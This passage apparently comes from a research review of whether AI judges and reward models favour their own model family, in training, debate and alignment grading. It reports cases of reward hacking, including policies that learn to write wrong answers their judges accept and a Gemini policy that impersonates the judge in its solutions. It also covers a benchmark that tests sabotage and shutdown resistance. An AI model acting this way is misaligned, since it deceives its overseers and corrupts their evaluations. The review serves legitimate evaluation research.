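| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Half a place is a large difference among only three contestants. Most of Claude's advantage came from grading, while most of GPT-4.1's came from writing the texts. The paper traces the advantage from writing the texts to repetition. In these languages, 22% of Gemini's texts got stuck repeating the same phrases, and a model tends to translate its own garbled text better than its rivals do. Keeping only the 50 most varied texts of each 200 reduced the advantage for all three models. As in the leakage experiments, the only available comparison is with the two rivals' rankings, which are not neutral.

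Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias nearly disappears in languages the models know well. This is true for translation out of English, where no model gained more than 0.15 places, but less true for chatbot prompts. Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias with English prompts, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high, the same as with Bemba prompts.

A contestant's test can still be useful for ranking weaker models. When the same three models wrote and graded Bemba tests for three open-weight models, all three graders ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B last.

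## Reward models from the same family as the trained model

Using a reward model from the same family as the policy can improve training, at least if the goal is a more capable policy. The main evidence is a set of experiments with a single policy. However, the policy may learn the reward model's preferences and errors, and a judge from the same family may then overlook them.

### The RewardBench 2 training runs

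Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace its text output with a single number, then train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones. Malik and colleagues then checked whether high scores predict good results in use.

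Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench 2 also tended to do better at best-of-n selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of several drafts. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early training stage of an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 drafts for each prompt from a set of standard benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the drafts it scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark results of the drafts they selected.

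The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, and averaged each policy's results on nine benchmarks. The policy started at 54.1, compared with 60.3 for the version of Tulu trained with DPO.

The table covers seven of the reward models, all trained with the same learning rate for one pass through their preference data. "Tulu" and "Skywork" are collections of preference pairs.

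| Reward model starts from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 drafts | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
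| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

With the same preference data, the Llama-based reward models scored higher on RewardBench 2 but produced policies three to six points worse. One produced a policy no better than that of a Tulu-based reward model that was trained on deliberately reversed preferences and scored only 42.0 on RewardBench 2. Repeated rows in the table differ by about one point, so the gap is probably not just chance. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't close the gap.

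The Llama-based models also did best at choosing among 16 drafts written by Tulu, so they could evaluate the policy's text well at the start of training. The problem must have come from the training process itself.

### Two branches of one family

Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model. Most studies of family bias would treat a Llama judge grading Tulu as a member of the same family, or at least as a borderline case. The RewardBench 2 result therefore compares models within one broad family. Reward models that started from a later stage of Tulu's training worked well, with policy scores of 59.8 and 59.9.

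The experiment included no reward models from outside the Llama lineage. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with Tulu's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because PPO is harder to set up when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers. The nine benchmarks also mainly measure capability, so the scores don't show whether a related reward model makes a policy more honest or less likely to cheat.

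Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the reward model itself. Developers who have to start from the policy's own branch can't pick another base model that might make a better one. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) built reward models from 40 language models and found that the best base model in each size group beat the usual Llama model by 3% to 14% on the original RewardBench.

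The reward models in RewardBench 2 also favored answers from models in their own family. Malik and colleagues had them rank answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than Llama- and Qwen-based reward models did, and the other two groups showed the same pattern. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained among reward models trained on the same preference data. In reinforcement learning, as in best-of-n selection, such a bonus matters only if it is larger for some of the policy's drafts than for others.

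### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

One possible explanation for the Llama-based models' failure is that their scores didn't separate the policy's typical answers widely enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation as

reward variance = the average of (reward − average reward)² over the answers the policy is likely to give

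Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, while variance depends on the distances between their scores. Suppose the policy is equally likely to give any of four answers. One reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for a variance of 0.05. Another scores them 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53, for a variance of 0.0005. The two are equally accurate, but the second pushes the policy much more weakly toward the better answers.

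Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount, and this bound is proportional to variance^(−1/3). In the example, the second reward model has one hundredth of the variance, so its lower bound is about 4.6 times as high. Multiplying its scores by ten would remove the difference, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even then, a reward model can have low variance for a policy if it mostly separates answers that the policy never gives, so the best reward model can differ from one policy to another.

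Best-of-n selection avoids this problem because it takes the top-scoring draft, however narrow the lead. So a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, which fits the high correlation Malik and colleagues found for selection.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia 2.8B, against several reward models and used a separate, stronger reward model as the gold standard. One of the training rewards ranked every pair of answers correctly but had low variance, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one pass through the prompts, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures are rough because they come from only about six reward models. Accuracy matters more as training continues,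 because the policy eventually exploits the reward model's errors.

In this experiment, Razin and colleagues trained every reward model from the policy's own starting model and varied the preference data, so lineage can't explain the differences in variance. The variance was 0.314 when the policy had written none of the answer pairs in the data and 0.630 when it had written all of them. Training on the policy's text may therefore matter more than sharing an ancestor with the policy. In a second experiment, with Pythia and Llama policies and four public reward models, a Gemma model had the highest variance for every policy, though it is related to none of them. It was also inaccurate, so the policies learned to earn high rewards without improving much.

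Malik and colleagues don't report reward variances, so low variance is only a plausible explanation for their result. Another is that the policy exploited flaws in the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that those with better RewardBench scores didn't always produce better policies, and that vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. The policy trained with the 7B reward model tended to earn higher rewards by writing longer answers.

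Judges that give yes-or-no verdicts can also fail to separate answers simply by passing all of them. In many current training methods, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer passes. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore counts such groups, as well as measuring accuracy, when it compares training judges.

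### Reward models from other families

Reward models can successfully train policies from other families. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used five existing reward models to train four policies from three families. The table shows each policy's average gain in points across 20 benchmarks. The two Skywork reward models are built on Llama and Gemma, and WorldPM is built on Qwen2.5.

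| Reward model | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B (Llama) | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B (Gemma) | +1.9 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| WorldPM-72B (Qwen) | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |

WorldPM was best for every policy and the Gemma-based Skywork model was second, although none of the policies is a Gemma model. For the Llama policy, two unrelated reward models did slightly better than the Llama-based one. The InternLM reward models helped the InternLM policy more than they helped the others, which could be a small advantage from sharing a model family. But the two best reward models are also the largest, and differences in size and preference data could easily hide a modest effect.

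These results are consistent with RewardBench 2, because the policies here had already finished their developers' training and had less room to improve than Tulu 3 8B SFT. But the results do show that a mismatch in lineage isn't always a serious handicap.

Two studies of rubric-based training also found little difference between judges. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy learned from its own verdicts, from those of two larger Qwen models, or from those of Llama 3.1 8B. Its average score on four medical and scientific benchmarks was 44.6 with its own verdicts, 44.7 with Llama's, and 45.2 and 45.3 with those of the larger Qwen models. The judge that produced the 45.3 average appears to be the same model that graded the final answers, so its small lead is suspect. *QUBRIC* (2026) reports that three training judges of very different sizes produced comparable policies,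 as graded by a Claude model.

### Values that come with the base model

A reward model inherits values as well as skills from the language model it starts from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

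Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data. In one run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. With about 100,000 pairs or more, most of it disappeared. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that group used a training method that preserves more of the original language model.

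These are mostly tests of one-word answers, and Christian and colleagues didn't train a policy on the rewards. If the values do pass to the policy, a reward model from the policy's own family would probably reinforce leanings the policy already has, while one from another family would probably push it toward that family's leanings. A judge from the reward model's family might rate either outcome as normal.

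### Policies trained on their own verdicts

In the extreme case, the trained model is its own reward model. In self-rewarding training, a 2024 method reviewed in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model writes several answers, scores them, and trains on pairs made from its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Xu, Zhu and colleagues reported in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) that self-refinement, a similar loop, made a model's text more fluent but increased the model's bias toward its own output.

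Researchers still use self-judging, at least for comparison. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline in which a Qwen3.5 9B policy learns from the verdicts of a frozen copy of itself.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested self-judging on school math problems with known answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered the problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, so it made many mistakes. It judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the acceptance rate hardly changed, so the increase came from rewarding the model according to its own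 judgments.

Zhou also gave the policy's answers to judges not used in training. The table shows the share of the policy's wrong answers each judge marked as correct.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |

The policy had learned to make mistakes that judges from other families also missed. Llama passed the fewest wrong answers, but Gemma passed as many as the training judge did, so using a judge unrelated to the policy did not guarantee protection.

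When Zhou trained the Qwen policy on Llama's verdicts, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy was 40 points, compared with 74 when Qwen judged itself. Part of that difference existed before training because Llama was a stricter judge. Pass rates from before training imply a gap of about 33 points for Llama and 51 for Qwen, so the gap grew by roughly 7 points with Llama and 23 with self-judging. This is some evidence that an unrelated judge is harder to exploit, but the Llama result comes from a small sample and has a margin of error of 9 points.

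The Qwen judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, but it tended to accept whatever answer it saw, so its errors didn't come mainly from gaps in knowledge that it shared with the policy. When it had to write down its own answer before considering the policy's, it passed only about 1% of the policy's wrong answers.

The problem was also much smaller when the policy made few mistakes. With its reasoning restored, the same model was right 84% of the time, and the gap after training was 9 points. Inflation of this kind can't exceed the share of wrong answers.

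### Measuring the trained policy

A developer can reasonably train a policy with a reward model from the same family if that produces a better policy. But that reward model may be the wrong judge of the result, because showing that the policy is better requires a grader with different preferences and blind spots. RewardBench 2 separates the two roles by training policies against reward models and measuring the resulting policies on benchmarks.

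Gains are often smaller under an outside judge than under the training judge, and a shared model family is only one possible reason. In *Grad2Reward*, the self-judged Qwen policy gained 10.3 points on average under a larger Qwen grader and about 7.5 under a Mistral grader. Two Llama policies also gained less under the Mistral grader, 3.5 points instead of 5.4 and 3.3 instead of 4.2. The Qwen grader isn't related to the Llama policies, so the difference is probably due to the Qwen grader giving larger improvements in general rather than to family bias.

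*How2Everything* (2026), a study of step-by-step instructions, rescored three trained policies with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy gained 13.2 points under the study's own judge but about 9.2 under both outside judges. Across the three policies, the gains under the outside judges were between 64% and 105% of the original gains. Most of the improvement therefore held up under other judges, although they may share some of the original judge's preferences.

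A related judge can also underestimate an improvement. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) changed an agent's prompt instead of its weights, using rewards from judges in the agent's own family. It also compared the family judge with Claude Opus 4.8 and one human labeler on 48 items. Claude agreed with the human at least as often as the family judge did, and the family judge was more lenient. Yet on 12 test tasks, the gain was 0.129 by Claude's scores and only 0.069 by the family judges' scores. Leniency toward both versions of an agent largely cancels out when their scores are subtracted, but it can hide an improvement if the old version already scores high.

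Using a differently named model for each role doesn't always keep the roles separate. To reduce circularity, *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a Qwen policy, a Gemma model to evaluate features of the policy's answers, and a Gemini model as the final judge. Qwen is unrelated to the other two, but Gemma and Gemini are both Google models.

### Kinship at a fixed accuracy

An experiment would have to compare related and unrelated reward models of equal accuracy to show that shared lineage itself helps or harms training. None of the experiments above was designed to do this. RewardBench 2 contains one near match, a Tulu-based reward model that scored 68.7 and a Llama-based one that scored 69.4. The Tulu-based model produced a policy that scored 59.8, and the Llama-based model produced one that scored 56.4. But the Tulu-based model had trained on both sets of preference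 data and the Llama-based one on only the Tulu set, so lineage may not fully explain the difference.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, came closer to a controlled test, though they didn't vary the model family. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic problems, using artificial rewards made by adding errors to correct rewards. This let them separately adjust the number of errors, whether the errors favored wrong answers or penalized right ones, and how closely the rewards followed the answers the model currently favored.

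Rewards that agreed more closely with the policy's own answers helped when the policy's most common answer was right and did harm when it was wrong. For the same number of errors, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. This raises a concern about reward models related to the policy, because a mistake they share with it is likely to be rewarded.

The models needed for a direct test already exist. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) trained copies of a small Qwen3 policy against reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, some built on Qwen3 and others on Llama, to see whether the outcome of training on a new reward could be predicted. Two reward models in that series score nearly the same on RewardBench 2. The one built on Qwen3 4B scores 75.5, and the one built on Llama 3.2 3B scores 74.7. An experimenter could train the same Qwen policy against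 each, check that their reward variances are similar, and have graders from neither family compare the two trained policies. Adding tests for deception or cheating would extend the comparison to alignment, which RewardBench 2 largely doesn't measure.

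## Debates judged by a relative of the debaters

A policy trained on its own verdicts can learn to write wrong answers that judges accept. Debate is a proposed remedy because it gives a second model an incentive to point out the errors. But the second model is usually a copy of the first, and the judge often comes from the same family. Debate has helped related judges a lot in some experiments and not at all in others. The published results don't show how much the relationship itself affects a judge's accuracy.

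### Debate and consultancy

The two debaters argue for opposite answers, usually over a few rounds, before a judge that is weaker than they are or lacks information they have. Researchers hope a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They normally run each question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one, so a judge that always believes the consultant scores 50%.

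### When favoritism cancels

The bonus model from earlier extends easily to debate:

log-odds of choosing answer 1 = c₁ − c₂ + b × (r₁ − r₂)

Here c is how convincing the case for each answer is, b is the judge's bonus for its relatives, and r is 1 if a relative of the judge made the case and 0 otherwise. When copies of one model argue both sides, r₁ equals r₂ and the bonus cancels out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about its own debates. Both that paper and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) measure a judge's accuracy only on debates between identical copies.

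The bonus doesn't cancel when different models debate. Suppose a fair judge would pick the correct answer 70% of the time whichever model defends it, and b is 0.4. The biased judge picks the correct answer 77.7% of the time when its relative defends it and 61.0% when the rival does. Its average accuracy barely falls, to 69.3%, but its relative wins 58.3% of the debates instead of 50%. Researchers have debaters swap sides so that neither gets the easier answers, but swapping doesn't remove this advantage.

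Accuracy can also hide the bonus in consultancy. If a fair judge accepts 70% of a consultant's correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the judge's accuracy is 65%. With the same bonus, those rates rise to about 78% and 50%. Accuracy falls only to 64%, but the judge now accepts half of the wrong answers.

When both debaters are copies of the same model, a judge's bias toward that model's writing cancels out, but a false belief it shares with them still gives the debater defending that belief an advantage from the start. This matters less when the judge can't see the source text, since it then has few beliefs of its own about the answer.

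The cancellation may also be imperfect. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. A copy arguing for an answer it would normally reject may write less naturally, so a judge that favors its family's usual style could lean toward the answer the family would normally give.

### GPT-4 Turbo debating in front of three judges

Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. The judge saw only the arguments. GPT-4 Turbo played both debaters. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument and used the one most likely to persuade a judge.

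| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4 Turbo judged more accurately than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The debaters were also GPT-4 Turbo, but it was the most capable of the three judges, so its accuracy isn't evidence that being the same model as the debaters makes a judge more accurate.

A tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models, provides a better check. All three judges saw the same matches, and the researchers looked for signs that a judge ranked its own model higher. They found no clear ones. Their published win rates support this:

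| Result, in percent | Claude 2.1 judging | GPT-3.5 judging | GPT-4 Turbo judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's wins against Claude 2.1, one draft each | 60.7 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| GPT-3.5's wins against Claude models, average of six matches | 40.1 | 44.2 | 33.4 |
| GPT-3.5 with the best of 16 drafts, wins against GPT-3.5 with one | 72.8 | 64.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude 2.1 with the best of 4 drafts, wins against Claude 2.1 with one | 58.5 | 54.9 | 59.9 |

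In the first row, the Claude judge gave GPT-4 Turbo slightly more wins than GPT-4 Turbo gave itself. The GPT-3.5 judge seems to have trouble telling good arguments from bad ones, which may explain why it appears to favor itself in the second row. Its result is the closest to 50% both there and in the third row, where favoritism can't matter because both debaters are GPT-3.5.

In the last two rows, GPT-4 Turbo chose the drafts, and the chosen drafts did best when GPT-4 Turbo also judged. They did nearly as well when Claude 2.1 judged, so most of what persuaded one model also persuaded the other. The remaining difference could come from fitting the arguments to the judge or from GPT-4 Turbo being a better judge. Khan and colleagues lean toward the first explanation for a similar result, in which Claude 2.1 debating with the best of 16 drafts ranked fourth when GPT-4 Turbo judged but seventh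 when Claude 2.1 judged.

Choosing both sides' drafts to suit the judge didn't make the judge less accurate. GPT-4 Turbo judged less accurately when the researchers had GPT-4's base model choose the drafts instead, but that may be because the base model, which had a strong position bias, chose worse arguments.

### Gemini debates without a hidden text

In the 2024 experiments by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, with Gemini Pro 1.5 on both sides, judges did better with debate than with consultancy on reading tasks and on "closed" tasks, such as math and logic, where nobody has extra information. On the closed tasks, the researchers also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone:

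| Judge | Relation to the debaters | Effect of debate on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Same model | Lower |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Same family | No significant difference |
| Gemma 7B | Same developer | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Unrelated | Higher (p = 0.037) |

Only GPT-3.5, the judge unrelated to the debaters, benefited from debate, as one would expect if shared mistakes made debate less useful. But two of the other results have simpler explanations. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters and had little to learn from them, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments. The fairest comparison is between GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, which were about equally good judges. The p-value for Gemini Pro 1.0 was 0.1, so the difference between the two may not be real.

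An earlier attempt by Khan and colleagues also counts against the kinship explanation. They had GPT-4 debate without a hidden text in front of Claude 2, an unrelated and weaker judge, and found no improvement.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues read through 12 logic questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 got wrong as a judge. Eleven of the failures came from the judge's own faulty logic, even though the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's case. That debater was a copy of the judge, so the model was able to find the flaw. The failures therefore look more like lapses in judging than an inability shared by all copies.

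When the researchers held debates between different models, both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than expected from its general ability. The researchers speculate that the judges favored their own model family. No unrelated judge rated the same debates, so GPT-3.5 may just have been a poor debater.

### Newer debates with judges from several families

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) had seven judges rank the same four debaters: Mistral Large, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B. Six judges produced the same order, with Mistral Large first. GPT-4o, one of the six, gave Mistral Large 215 wins and its own smaller relative, GPT-4o Mini, 191. The seventh judge, Mistral 7B, was too weak to tell the debaters apart. Judges could still slightly favor their relatives without changing the order, because the four debaters differ so much in strength.

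*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before reading the debate and again afterward.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
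|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge related to the debaters, lost more accuracy than any other judge except the tiny Gemma model. In a second test, the researchers gave each judge a true or false belief about the topic in advance. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only one of the five large judges whose accuracy didn't rise.

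Claude Sonnet 4's 6-point drop in accuracy after the debate is suggestive, but neither kind of kinship effect explains it well. Both debaters were Claude models, so a preference for Claude's writing should have helped them equally. A mistake that the judge shared with the debaters should have lowered its accuracy before the debate too. A judge that starts out mostly right can also lose accuracy just by being easy to sway. If Claude Sonnet 4 had changed its answer at random on 9% of the questions, its accuracy would have fallen by the same amount. The drop also isn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

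Consultancy could have helped, because favoritism doesn't cancel out in that setup. Claude Sonnet 4's score as judge fell from 84.4% to 76.6% when a single Opus consultant argued with it, but Carro and colleagues didn't run consultancy with any other model as the judge. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but didn't improve with consultancy.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also compares several types of judge, and debate beat consultancy with every type. The types differ in whether the judge plays a human persona, not in model family.

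### Related judges can gain a lot

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a format closer to ordinary grading. One model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to verdicts of "correct" and "incorrect".

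| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 |
| Code | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B | +1.4 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

Every judge is related to its debaters, yet in three pairs debate reduced the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, so kinship doesn't prevent a large gain. Because all the pairs share it, kinship also can't explain why debate failed in the other two. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of checking them.

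This format leaves more room for shared mistakes because the critic can agree with the proposer. If both use the same model, the critic may accept the proposer's wrong solution, and the judge then sees that both support it. A critic from another model family might catch more errors, but the study didn't include one.

### Training debaters against a related judge

Training debaters puts more pressure on a judge than a single debate does. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters against copies of themselves raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while consultancy brought no such gain. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher on the project explains that the team trained a new judge because one in earlier work had believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so it could accept wrong answers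 even without a bias toward its own model family.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard math problems with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward when the judge called it correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

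The baseline's accuracy soon fell while its reward kept rising, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic. With debate, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with the baseline's 72.6%, and stayed near that peak. Training directly on the true answers gave 77.3%.

Debate therefore protected the judge from a policy related to it, at least in math. But the judge could still be exploited, and in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and policy share similar designs and training data. Every run used the same Gemini judge model, so the experiments can't show whether an unrelated judge would have resisted the baseline's tricks better, or whether debate would have helped that judge as much.

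They also tested a mild form of misalignment by instructing the model to give wrong answers. Training against the judge overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak with or without a critic. Because the model learned to stop giving wrong answers, the experiment didn't test whether a related judge can recognize deception.

### An experiment that would isolate kinship

Isolating the effect of kinship requires varying the judge's family and the debaters' family separately, as Khan and colleagues did. They had GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1 judge the same debates, some between copies of an OpenAI model and others between copies of an Anthropic model. GPT-4 Turbo was the most accurate judge throughout, including in the Claude debates, so ability seems to have mattered more than kinship. But the researchers didn't report a separate effect of kinship on accuracy,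 and hiding the story from the judge left little room for the judge and debaters to make the same mistakes.

An experiment without a hidden text could measure that effect with two judges, A and B, and two sets of debates on the same questions, one between copies of a stronger model from A's family and one between copies of a stronger model from B's. Let g(A, B) be the change in judge A's accuracy after it reads the debates by B's relative. Then

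kinship effect = ½ × [g(A, A) + g(B, B) − g(A, B) − g(B, A)]

A judge that is generally better at following debates raises one positive and one negative term equally, so the effect of its skill cancels out. The effect of debaters being generally more helpful cancels out in the same way.

Carro and colleagues already have half of the data needed to measure the kinship effect. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 were almost equally accurate before the Opus debates. Afterward, Sonnet 4's accuracy was 6.3 points lower and GPT-5.2's was 5.6 points higher. The other half would come from having both judges evaluate debates by an OpenAI model about as strong as Opus 4.5. If each judge's accuracy changed by the same amount as before, the kinship effect would be zero and the difference would come from the judges themselves. If the two changes were swapped, the kinship effect would be about −12 points.

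When both debaters are copies of the same model, any favoritism a judge has toward its relatives cancels out. Debates between the Claude and OpenAI models, judged by relatives of both sides, would reveal it. The experimenter could look for shared mistakes by separating the questions that a judge and its relative both get wrong on their own. To test whether the results carry over to alignment grades, the science questions could be replaced with logs of AI agents, including some agents that had secretly sabotaged their task.

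## How AI developers grade their own models' alignment

Anthropic has published alignment tests in which one Claude model wrote the scenarios, played the user and graded both other Claude models and competitors' models. Only a few studies have checked whether a model used this way grades its own developer's models more leniently. Most of them find little leniency, but their margins of error are so wide that they could have missed a bias as large as the score gaps between the best models.

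### One Claude model in every role

Bloom is an Anthropic tool that turns a description of a behavior into a test. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Bloom*, a model first works out what the description covers, then writes scenarios meant to bring the behavior out. It next plays the user, and any software tools, in a conversation with the contestant. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appears. The main result is

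elicitation rate = share of conversations that score 7 or more

For the published benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 did all of these jobs. The 16 contestants included Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, along with rivals such as Grok 4. The benchmark tested each contestant in 300 conversations per behavior, for four behaviors: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage on instruction, resisting shutdown, and favoring itself when asked to be a neutral judge.

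A relationship between the evaluator and a contestant can affect the score before grading starts. The researchers instructed Claude models to show odd traits, such as growing steadily peppier, and had four different models run the conversations. Opus 4.1 was the best at exposing the traits. GPT-5 barely brought out the peppiness. The altered and normal models scored about one point apart in its conversations, compared with about six points in the other models' conversations. The test included only Claude models as contestants, so it doesn't show whether Opus 4.1 is as good at drawing bad behavior out of GPT or Gemini models. If it is better at this with Claude models, the benchmark will make Claude look worse than it should.

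### What a correlation with human labels can miss

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues labeled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviors, and compared their labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. They say these two probably did best partly because the team had refined its prompts by looking at those models' failures. With only 40 transcripts, the margin of error for Opus 4.1's correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.93.

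Even a much higher correlation wouldn't rule out leniency toward one family. Suppose a judge matches the human labels exactly, except that it takes d points off the misbehavior score of any transcript by a relative. If relatives wrote a share q of the transcripts and misbehave about as much as other models, then

correlation = 1 / √(1 + q(1 − q) × d² / s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the human scores. With a quarter of the transcripts from relatives, a discount of one point and a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is still 0.99. But a relative's conversation that deserves a 7 now gets a 6 and drops out of the elicitation rate. If 30% of its conversations deserve a 7 or higher, and a third of those deserve exactly 7, its reported rate is 20%.

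To find such a discount, researchers would have to compare the judge's judgments with those of humans separately for related and unrelated contestants, and forty transcripts don't leave many in each group.

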